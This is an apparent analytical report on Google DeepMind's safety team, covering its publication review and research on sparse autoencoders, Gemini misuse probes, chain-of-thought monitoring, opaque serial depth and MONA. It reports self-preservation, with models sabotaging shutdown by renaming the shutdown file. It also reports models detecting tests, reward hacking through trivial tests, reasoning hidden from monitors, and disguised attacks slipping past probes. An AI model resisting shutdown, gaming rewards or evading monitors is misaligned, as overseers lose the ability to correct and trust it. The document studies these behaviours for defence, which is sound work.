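The refusal rate is the number of papers refused divided by the number submitted, leaving aside papers still under review. Suppose a safety team has published 60 papers. If reviewers refused 3 others, the rate is 3 out of 63, or about 5%. If they refused 30, it is 30 out of 90, or about 33%. The public sees the same 60 papers in both cases, so readers can't calculate the rate from published papers alone, however many they read or how closely they read them.

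Unpublished work also makes it hard to compare companies. Shah wrote in 2025 that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had produced similar numbers of AGI safety papers over 2023 and 2024, even though Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team. He called this a "very dumb baseline" and noted that a proper comparison would have to include each company's non-public work, which is hard to estimate. The similar counts are decent evidence that Google's bureaucracy hadn't severely limited the team's output by then, but a third of the team's papers could still have gone unpublished.

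In the same hiring post, from February 2025, Shah named six things he hoped the team would accomplish by the end of the year. He named them before anyone could know which would lead to publications, so they are the nearest thing to a full list of the team's work, published and unpublished.

| Goal for 2025 | Public result by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a roadmap for AGI safety | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* |
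| Develop misuse mitigations and sketch a safety case based on them | None in the 2026 summary |
| Build more tests of stealth and similar abilities, and monitors for deceptive alignment | The stealth and situational awareness paper, for the tests |
| Study how far monitors can rely on written reasoning | Several papers on chain of thought |
| Show debate beating strong baselines on a realistic task | None |
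| Prepare safeguards based on model internals | The probes paper |

Four of the six goals led to at least some published work. The other two are in debate and mitigations, where Shah and Farquhar acknowledge unpublished work. This makes it less likely that a large category of safety research has gone unpublished without acknowledgement, though a check against six broad goals could easily miss a single awkward paper.

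The team may have missed the other two goals or met them internally, so these gaps don't count as refusals to publish either. Only the roadmap goal mentioned publishing, and Shah expected the team to achieve four or five of the six goals. A list like this would be more informative if it named individual papers and the team later reported what happened to each one.

### Topics that researchers avoid

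Self-censorship, in which researchers drop topics they expect reviewers to refuse, makes even an accurate refusal rate misleading.

Suppose researchers have 100 ideas for papers. They drop 30 because they expect trouble in review and submit the other 70, of which reviewers refuse 7. The refusal rate is 10%, but review has kept 37 of the 100 papers from being published. If the researchers learn to predict those 7 refusals and drop those papers too, the refusal rate falls to zero, but the same 37 papers remain unpublished. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that reviewers are lenient or that researchers know what not to submit.

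Someone outside the company might still take up some of the 30 dropped ideas and test them on open-weight models, perhaps with advice from ASAT. But an outsider can't easily do this for ideas that depend on how Google trains Gemini.

Carlini wrote that from outside "it might look like I've been publishing just fine", but that he had managed it only by forcing his papers through, regardless of the rules. A colleague with less seniority or patience might have given up on the same papers. Carlini wanted research on security flaws to be open by default, and papers to be free of "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He said DeepMind's leadership did not share these beliefs and that approval had become considerably harder as a result, though he praised his immediate managers. A published paper may therefore have been difficult to get approved, and its wording may not be what its authors would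 have chosen.

There is no comparable testimony from ASAT. Its members largely choose their own projects, provided they can find collaborators and convince Shah that the work would plausibly reduce risk. He put his own influence over the team's priorities at about half, a figure he called "completely made up". If he steered people away from subjects that reviewers dislike, the effect on the published work could be large. But in his writing he encourages projects that draw on confidential knowledge and that Google will want to adopt. Those are the projects most likely to run into commercial review, so the team doesn't seem to choose topics mainly for ease of publication, and it may have accepted that some of the results will stay inside Google.

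Shah wrote that bureaucracy at Google DeepMind "sometimes" tries to "block things for silly reasons", and that the team escalates important cases. He thought this happened rarely to any one researcher. He was discussing bureaucracy in general and did not mention paper review, but escalation takes effort, so people are likely to save it for the work they care about most.

### Looking for a six-month delay

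Shah also wrote that bureaucracy adds "significant serial time / delays", which he considered tolerable because researchers can work on other projects while they wait. For the same reason, an embargo would barely show in a count of papers. If a team that finishes 1.4 outputs a month starts holding each one for six months, it will publish about eight fewer than expected during the first six months. After that, delayed papers come out as fast as new ones are finished, and the monthly total returns to normal.

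Detecting a delay therefore requires knowing when a paper was finished and when it came out. Public sources give at least approximate dates for both in only a few cases.

The roadmap for AGI safety came out on 2 April 2025. An internal draft existed by February and may have been much older, but it was used for planning and wasn't a finished paper.

When Wiblin interviewed him on 4 December 2025, Shah expected the paper on opaque serial depth to come out soon. It was public by July 2026, up to eight months later, but the date it was finished is unknown.

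The timing of a partner team's paper on harmful manipulation is slightly more consistent with an embargo. When Shah gave the interview, Google had already reported results from its manipulation tests on Gemini 3 Pro, but the paper had not yet come out. It too was public by July 2026. The gap was long enough for a six-month embargo, but the ordinary work of turning a usable test into a paper could also explain it.

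The dates on Google DeepMind's website can make publication delays look longer than they were. The site lists the stealth and situational awareness paper under 15 July 2026, more than seven months after the Gemini 3 Pro safety report that drew on it, but the paper was in Shallow Review's list by April. Using the website's date would overstate the delay by at least ten weeks.

These cases neither show nor rule out a six-month embargo. It is easier to show that a particular paper wasn't held for six months. If a paper tests a Gemini model and comes out less than six months after Google finished building that model, the authors can't have waited six months after completing the work. A longer gap doesn't show whether they waited, because they may have started late or written slowly.

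## Interpretability releases: Gemma Scope and work on Gemini's internals

Interpretability research offers a good range of cases for judging how Google treats safety research, because it covers both Gemma, which anyone can download, and Gemini, whose internals only Google can examine. Nanda's team has released two large sets of free tools for studying Gemma and has written about a safeguard inside Gemini.

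### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A single number in the list rarely stands for one concept. The usual explanation is that the model has more concepts than numbers to store them in, so it represents each concept as a direction spread across many numbers.

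A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train separately to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation, x, into a much longer list of feature values, f(x), nearly all of them zero:

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

Here W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and σ is a rule that sets weak values to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the few features that remain:

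x̂ = Df(x) + c

Each column of D is one direction, and a feature's value determines how much of its direction goes into the sum. The list c is another set of offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the number of nonzero features multiplied by λ. Without the second term, the SAE could use thousands of features at once, and f(x) would be no easier to interpret than x.

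Google's SAEs use JumpReLU as the activation function σ, with a learned threshold for each feature. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The older ReLU function sets only negative values to zero, so many small positive ones remain.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x = (3.2, 3.9), and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder measures how far x points along each direction and gets 3.2, 3.9 and 5.04. If every threshold is 4.5, JumpReLU keeps only the last value, so f(x) = (0, 0, 5.04). The decoder multiplies 5.04 by (0.6, 0.8) and gets (3.024, 4.032), which is close to x. The squared error is about 0.048. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.148.

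An SAE that used the first two features could rebuild x exactly, but the penalty for using both would give it a loss of 0.2, so training would favour the single feature. If λ were 0.01, the loss would be 0.058 with the single feature and 0.02 with the two features, so training would favour the exact answer. The researchers' choice of λ therefore affects which features the SAE finds, which is one reason to doubt that those features are simply the model's own concepts.

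### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) publicly released more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. It places SAEs at three points in a layer: after attention, which moves information between tokens; after the MLP, which processes each token separately; and on the residual stream, the running total that the model passes to the next layer.

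The work took over 20% of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations to disk, because storing them was much cheaper than running Gemma again for every SAE. Lieberum and colleagues said they released the SAEs partly because few groups outside industry could afford to train a full set. They added that some of the best-known SAEs were for proprietary models, which made it harder for others to build on them.

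McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the tools to all five sizes of Gemma 3.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | August 2024 | December 2025 |
| Models | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Layers | All of 2B and 9B, three of 27B | All |
| Features per SAE | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
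| Versions for chat models | Three layers of 9B | Every model |
| Transcoders | One set, for 2B | Every layer of every model |
| Tools spanning several layers | None | Some for every model, more for 270M and 1B |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 |

The five Gemma 3 models have 188 layers in total. Three locations, two widths and two sparsity settings per layer give 2,256 SAEs, and including the chat versions doubles that to 4,512. This count excludes the additional widths that the team trained at four layers of each model. The licence lets anyone copy and adapt the tools, even commercially, provided they credit Google.

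A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Researchers can use transcoders to trace how features in one layer affect features in a later one, which helps them study behaviour that takes several steps, such as a model complying with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. Tools that span every layer take a lot of compute to train because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, and the team trained them only for the two smallest models.

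Outsiders have used both releases. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a demonstration on the Neuronpedia website, lets visitors examine safety-relevant features in Gemma 3 from a browser. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study a stage of training that ASAT has studied in Gemini. Outsiders can repeat that kind of work on Gemma, but not ASAT's work on Gemini.

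The Gemma Scope 2 paper is dated 16 September 2025 on its cover and came out in December. It cites a paper from October, so the team was still editing it after the cover date. Google therefore can't have held the finished version for six months, though a free tool for Gemma was unlikely to fall under the embargo anyway.

### What the tools cannot show about Gemini

An SAE works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. To use one, a researcher has to run the model, copy its activations and feed them to the encoder. Anyone can do this with Gemma. People who use Gemini send text to Google's servers and get text back, so they don't have access to its activations.

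Google can release SAEs for Gemma without exposing Gemini's weights or training data. SAEs for Gemini would reveal details of its architecture that Google doesn't publish, even to people who couldn't run the SAEs. The decoder needs one row for every number in an activation, so its size would show how wide the model is, and a full set of SAEs would also show how many layers it has.

Outsiders can use Gemma Scope 2 to look for signs of deception in Gemma 3, but they can't check whether Gemini has the same features. They also can't check Google's account of what happens inside Gemini, or whether a monitor that works on Gemma would work on Gemini. Results may carry over between models that the same company trained in similar ways, but only Google can test whether results from Gemma hold for Gemini.

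Gemma and Gemini are easy to confuse because their names are similar. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) said that the tools interpret "Gemini 3 models", but they interpret Gemma 3. A reader who believed the article would think that Google had opened its main commercial model to inspection.

### A test that sparse autoencoders failed

By early 2025 Nanda's team had put much of its effort into SAEs without knowing how well they worked, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with the features SAEs find. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested whether SAEs could help with a practical task, and reported in March 2025 that a simpler method did it better.

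The team trained detectors to identify harmful intent in a user's prompt, including prompts with a jailbreak attached. It used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and trained the detectors on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some of the harmless prompts were meant to look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

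The baseline was a linear probe, which combines all the numbers in an activation into one score. The SAE detectors used only a few features, sometimes just one. The researchers expected this to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that relied on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Detectors using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. Detectors using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

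The SAEs also seemed to discard useful information. A linear probe trained on their reconstructed activations scored 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones than a probe trained on the original activations.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One feature that separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, and doing so probably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a parallel study that Nanda co-wrote, found that simpler methods could catch such flaws about as well.

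Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the test didn't measure what the team said it did. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce a better detector, because harmful intent, as labeled in the datasets, may not be a simple mix of a few concepts. He thought the result counted against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs. His point is a good one, but it doesn't make SAEs more useful for catching harmful requests. The team replied that this experiment was only one of its reasons. Several other practical tests had failed, SAEs had many technical flaws, and their few successes seemed contrived or limited to exploring data.

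Later work has added to the doubts about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give basic SAE research a lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. But they didn't abandon SAEs, and Gemma Scope 2, released nine months later, used two lessons from the post. It adapted existing SAEs to chat data instead of training new ones, and it penalised features that were active too often. By then the team was "less excited" about designing new kinds of SAE, and invited outsiders to compare SAEs with simple baselines.

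### What publishing the failure says about review

The March post shows that Google let a safety team say publicly that its main method had been disappointing, even though Google had spent a lot of computing power on Gemma Scope seven months earlier.

But the failure didn't reflect badly on a product. The experiments were on Gemma, Google wasn't selling the method, and the probe that beat it was a standard technique, so a reviewer worried about Gemini's reputation or secrets had little to object to. The post is good evidence that Google doesn't suppress negative results as such, but very weak evidence about what happens when Gemini fails.

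The post appeared days before the *Financial Times* reported the six-month embargo. It discusses research published only weeks earlier, which suggests a short wait for approval, though the authors could have added those references while they waited. Choosing a forum post over a paper may also have made approval easier, but nobody has said so.

### Probes for Gemini

The linear probe's success gave the team a method Google could use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team adapted probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It is the closest of the team's interpretability papers to a commercial system.

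To make a probe, researchers run labelled prompts through the model and train a small classifier to tell the activations of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a list of learned weights, w, and averages the results over the T tokens in the prompt:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·x_T) / T

If a probe's score passes a threshold, Google can step in instead of letting Gemini answer as usual. Probes add little computation because Gemini already computes the activations when it reads the prompt. Running a second language model of similar ability on every prompt could double the computation.

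The average fails when an attacker hides a short request in a long document. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens. The 20 tokens that request malware score 10 each, and the rest score −1. The average is about −0.9998, almost the same as for a harmless document.

Taking the highest score instead of the average would catch the request, but it would also create false alarms. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the alarm about 59% of the time.

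Kramár and colleagues tried several compromises. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token in the average. A MultiMax probe adds up the highest scores from several sets of weights. The probe they selected for further experiments takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a single odd token matters less than a suspicious phrase. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs.

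The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| Detector | False alarms on long, harmless prompts | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
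| MultiMax probe | 7.76% | 0.4% | 44.78% | 5.35% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Selected ten-token probe | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 1.72% | 4.76% | 27.61% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector | 0.2% | 13.42% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the detector | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

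The new designs largely solved the problem of long prompts without being trained on them. They helped much less with disguised attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten a harmful request as a story. The selected probe missed 42% of those. Its overall error still looks small because the weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting is reasonable for a product where very few users are attackers, but the column for disguised attacks is more relevant to someone worried about a single determined attacker.

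One sentence in the paper says a version of the ten-token probe outperformed every language model tested, but the paper's results show Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro doing better. The paper makes a better case for combining the probe with Flash. The combined system used the probe's answer when the probe was confident and sent the other cases to Flash. It had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

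### What the probe paper discloses

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the "successful deployment" of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. They give the formulas for their designs, describe each dataset and report where the probes fail. They also admit that AlphaEvolve, which they used to search for jailbreaks, sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring treated a missing reply as a success.

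A competitor could build similar probes from the paper, but an outsider couldn't use it to check Google's. The main text places the probes at "a layer from the middle of the model" without saying which one. It doesn't name the products whose traffic supplied the test data, the design that Google deployed or the threshold it chose. It also doesn't give the rate of false alarms or missed attacks since deployment, or explain what Gemini does when a probe goes off. Some of this would help attackers, so the reason for secrecy isn't necessarily commercial, though a rough count of how often the probes go off would help them much less.

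The paper is one of the better tests of whether safety work has to wait for publication, because rivals could use it. It appeared in January 2026 and cites Google's September 2025 announcement of an improved Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the experiments used that version, the paper came out less than four months after the model's release, so nobody held the finished work for six months.

That could mean that safety papers are exempt from the embargo, or that a reviewer applied the ordinary rules and decided this paper wasn't strategic. Anthropic had already published work in 2025 on probes that need little compute for the same purpose, and Kramár and colleagues used one of Anthropic's designs as a baseline, so Google was giving away less of an advantage than you might expect from the subject.

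The acknowledgements thank three people for "publication help", including Dragan, Shah's manager. The help may have been editing or getting the paper approved. If it was getting approval, the paper had a sponsor most researchers couldn't count on.

### An apparent case of self-preservation

Nanda's team also investigates whether alarming model behaviour has a harmless cause. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. OpenAI's o3 did so often and Gemini 2.5 Pro less often. Many people took this as a sign that AI systems were starting to protect themselves.

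Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to work through maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down. The model could comply by making the request anyway, but it could not then submit its answers. The researchers counted any other action, even looking at a file first, as a failure to comply.

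| What the model was facing | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An instruction to allow shutdown if a warning came | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. In the 16% of runs where Gemini didn't comply despite the basic instruction, it sometimes tried to rename the shutdown file or make it unusable. Its reasoning text in those runs included statements that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. The clearer instruction also worked on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

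The researchers concluded that Gemini was confused about which instruction mattered more. They considered the experiment poor evidence of a survival drive but did not claim to have ruled one out. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Gemini often suspected that the shutdown was part of a puzzle. Palisade's own attempts at clearer wording worked less well, even when Google's researchers tried them. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and also reports that behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was.

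A commenter on the post thought this missed the point, arguing that a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is already reasoning that staying on is useful, and that this reasoning applies to almost any task. Developers can't write an explicit instruction against every harmful action that might be useful in the same way. A team member replied that trying to finish one particular task was different from a general tendency to stay alive, and that the experiment gave no evidence of the general tendency. The two sides mostly agree about what Gemini did but disagree about whether this kind of reasoning will become more dangerous as models improve, which the experiment can't settle.

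Google published the post quickly. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and other writers were linking to the post by late August, so the researchers can't have waited six months after finishing it to publish. But the post suited Google, because Palisade had already published the bad news about Gemini and Google's researchers were offering a more innocent explanation. Even a company that examined unflattering safety findings closely would have had good reason to release this one. A better test would be a case in which the team investigated suspicious behaviour that nobody outside knew about and found that the worrying explanation was correct.

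### The pragmatic turn

The shutdown study used no SAEs. The researchers read Gemini's chain of thought, guessed that the model was confused, and tested the guess by changing the instructions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published around the start of December 2025, uses the study as an example of how the field should work.

Interpretability researchers had hoped to reverse-engineer a neural network almost completely. Wiblin summarised Nanda's current view of the most ambitious version of that hope as "probably dead". The team's main complaint is that researchers pursuing it had no good way to tell whether they were making progress. The team spent much of 2024 reducing the error in SAEs' reconstructions of activations, but it couldn't say how small the error needed to be or what reducing it would make possible. The team thinks it learned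 far more from practical tests like the one on harmful prompts.

The team's alternative is to start from a problem that matters for making AGI safe and choose a task on today's models that shows progress on it. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first and turning to complicated ones only when those fail. Its leading example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in certain safety tests. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the model could detect that it was being tested. When they weakened its internal representation of being in a test, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the original score was misleading.

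Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking only for himself. Gao thinks researchers are still making good progress towards simple and accurate accounts of how networks compute. He also argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

In the shutdown study, the researchers could explain Gemini's behaviour because its written reasoning showed what prompted it. A model that concealed its motives, or reasoned without words, might behave the same way and leave nothing useful to read. Nanda's team accepts part of this argument, since it is preparing for models without readable reasoning, including in its paper on DiffusionGemma. The team also doesn't want ambitious work to stop. It thinks the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on practical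 problems, and Gao's argument doesn't refute that narrower claim.

The pragmatic approach makes some work easier for outsiders to check and some harder. Experiments that need only prompts are easy to repeat, and BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a one-week project that set out to replicate Palisade's experiments. But the team now prefers to study the most capable models, and some of its best material is private, so outsiders have to rely on the examples Google chooses to publish. The team searched the transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's training, for instance, and found signs that the model had detected it was being tested, as well as outbursts such as "My trust in reality is fading".

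One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* welcomed the split between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as long as both teams "keep publishing their advances". Publishing will probably be harder for Nanda's team at Google DeepMind than it was in 2024, when the team ran most of its experiments on Gemma.

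## Papers on chain of thought, training and oversight

Much of ASAT's research on chain of thought avoids this difficulty because it rests on an argument about transformers in general. The team's training experiments are harder for a reviewer to decide on, since several of them use Gemini and relate to how Google makes it behave well.

### Why hard problems force a model to write

A transformer produces each token in one pass through its layers, and within a pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The model can return a result to its first layer only by writing a token and reading it on the next pass. If one pass could carry out 10 steps of reasoning and a plan needed 50, the model would have to write at least four intermediate tokens.

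*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for monitoring on this argument. It adds that people can usually understand what a model writes, because the model first learned language by imitating human text. A monitor that reads the chain of thought should therefore have a good chance of catching a model planning something complicated and harmful.

The argument applies only to tasks too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning anyway, and some have written "Let's hack" before cheating, but they could stop doing so. Korbak and colleagues also warned that a model might write down the innocent part of its reasoning and keep the rest in its activations, or that a harmful act might need little reasoning. Developers could make these problems worse by training the chain of thought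 to look good, or by building models that reason without words.

The paper has 41 authors, 11 of them at Google DeepMind and others at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all writing for themselves rather than their employers. They asked developers to publish measurements of how well a monitor can follow each model's reasoning, and to explain any decision to release a model whose reasoning can't be followed. The paper reveals nothing about Gemini, so a commercial reviewer had little reason to object, even though Google researchers were asking the company to disclose more. ASAT later built a simple way to take such measurements, described in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), which includes a prompt that lets any capable language model score how legible and complete a chain of thought is.

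### Opaque serial depth

How much a model can work out between one written token and the next depends on its design. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed measuring this by opaque serial depth, the longest sequence of basic operations a model can perform without passing through something a person can read. This measure is stricter than counting layers, because one layer may perform far more sequential operations than another.

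Each basic operation takes at most two numbers, and operations that can run side by side count as one step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps: the model adds two pairs at once, then adds the results. For each readable point u in the computation,

depth(u) = min over circuits C of (longest path in C)

Here a circuit computes u from the readable points before it, and the opaque serial depth is the largest depth(u) in the model. The definition limits circuit size because a giant lookup table could otherwise produce any answer in very few steps. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds.

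Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the opaque serial depth of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies a ReLU, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies a ReLU, which takes 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3, for a total depth of 9. If the network runs ten times, with each output becoming the next input, the depth stays at 9 when each output is a readable word but rises to as much as 90 when each output is a number that nobody can interpret.

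By the same method, Gemma 3 has a depth of at most 4,490 in its 1B size and 11,662 in its 27B size. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the larger figure. In a recurrent network, which carries unreadable information from each token to the next, doubling a long text would nearly double the depth. A model with a permanent memory that nobody can read has no limit on its depth.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Astra

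In September 2026, hidden reasoning became a public controversy. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) described a method called recurrent depth, which saves computing power but leaves part of the model's reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had co-written the position paper, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cited this as a sign that the worst fears were unfounded.

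Other tests suggest that a model's depth is an incomplete guide to what it can do without written reasoning. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports that, without such reasoning, Astra could do tasks about seven times as long as GPT-4 could, although Pachocki had said the two models' depths were within a factor of two. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* says that the tasks Astra completes half the time under this condition would probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Models can evidently learn to do more with each step, and as they do, fewer tasks require them to write out their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) says that such advances cast doubt on monitoring, but reports that developers can train a model to keep its written reasoning informative. ASAT has also published a roadmap for controlling AI agents, partly in case monitors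 can no longer use the chain of thought.

Depth still has the advantage that a company can calculate it before training begins. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, want companies to track and report it. Their paper, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, builds on Google DeepMind's definition by setting firmer rules for what counts as readable. The rules ignore ordinary post-training, even if it garbles the chain of thought, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

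Google DeepMind released code for calculating depth, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave figures only for Gemma, whose design is already public. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth closely follows the number of layers in open-weight models, so rivals could roughly estimate Gemini's layer count from an exact figure. A statement as vague as Pachocki's would reveal much less, so trade secrecy is a weaker reason for saying nothing.

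### DiffusionGemma

Most language models write from left to right, but DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision passes on its current tokens and a list of numbers for each position, which can blend several possible words. If those lists hide reasoning, the model can think for much longer than an ordinary Gemma without anyone being able to follow its reasoning.

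*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth under both assumptions and compares it with that of the Gemma 4 model of the same size.

| Model | Opaque serial depth, upper bound | Compared with Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the lists are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

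The last figure assumes the model makes all 48 revisions, but it usually stops after 12 to 16. The bounds can also be loose. For example, Gemma 4 26B has a higher bound than the larger Gemma 4 31B, at 13,750. The ratios between closely related models are probably more reliable than the figures themselves.

To find out which assumption was right, the researchers kept only the words in each list to which the model gave a probability above 3%. Its benchmark scores didn't change, so the other words seemed unnecessary. On 800 prompts from real users, over 85% of the kept words matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the final text, even in the earliest revisions. Most of the lists' content therefore seems to be guesses about the final text. The remaining words could still carry reasoning that a monitor would miss.

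In standard tests, monitors could follow DiffusionGemma about as well as they could follow Gemma 4. This may be partly because the answers were long enough to span many blocks, which the model writes in order.

Within a block, the model can change what it has already written, which an ordinary model can't do. When the researchers asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before explaining, it first wrote 9, then worked out the explanation and changed the answer to 8. (Counting 400 itself would give 9.) In another test, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and only then replaced it. A monitor reading only the finished answer would not see the 3 that the model had used in its calculation.

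The paper gives the formulas and settings that DiffusionGemma uses to choose words, which is more than Google publishes about Gemini. But Gemma models are open-weight, so a reviewer had few secrets to protect. Engels and colleagues called the model newly released, so the paper probably didn't wait six months after they finished it. They warned that the good result depends on this model's design, which keeps the lists close to the representations of ordinary words. A different design, or much more training on getting answers right, could make a later model harder to read.

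### MONA

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. A model can learn reward hacking, which means doing something that scores well but isn't what the developers wanted. Developers usually fix the reward when they notice a hack, but this won't help if the model has learned a plan too subtle for them to notice.

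Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed removing the incentive to set up such plans. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose an action a in a situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

A is an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as sensible. It gets no reward for a strategy that works for reasons the overseer can't see.

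In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and another if its code passed them. If the problem was to count the vowels in a word, for example, the model could write tests using "hmm" and "shh", which have none, and then write code that always returns zero.

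If correct tests earn 1 point and code earns up to 1 more, the expected total might be 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 points with thorough tests and 1 + 1 = 2 with easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the choice of tests with the whole total, so it favours easy tests. MONA credits that choice with only the first point, which is the same for both kinds of test, so training doesn't favour the easy ones.

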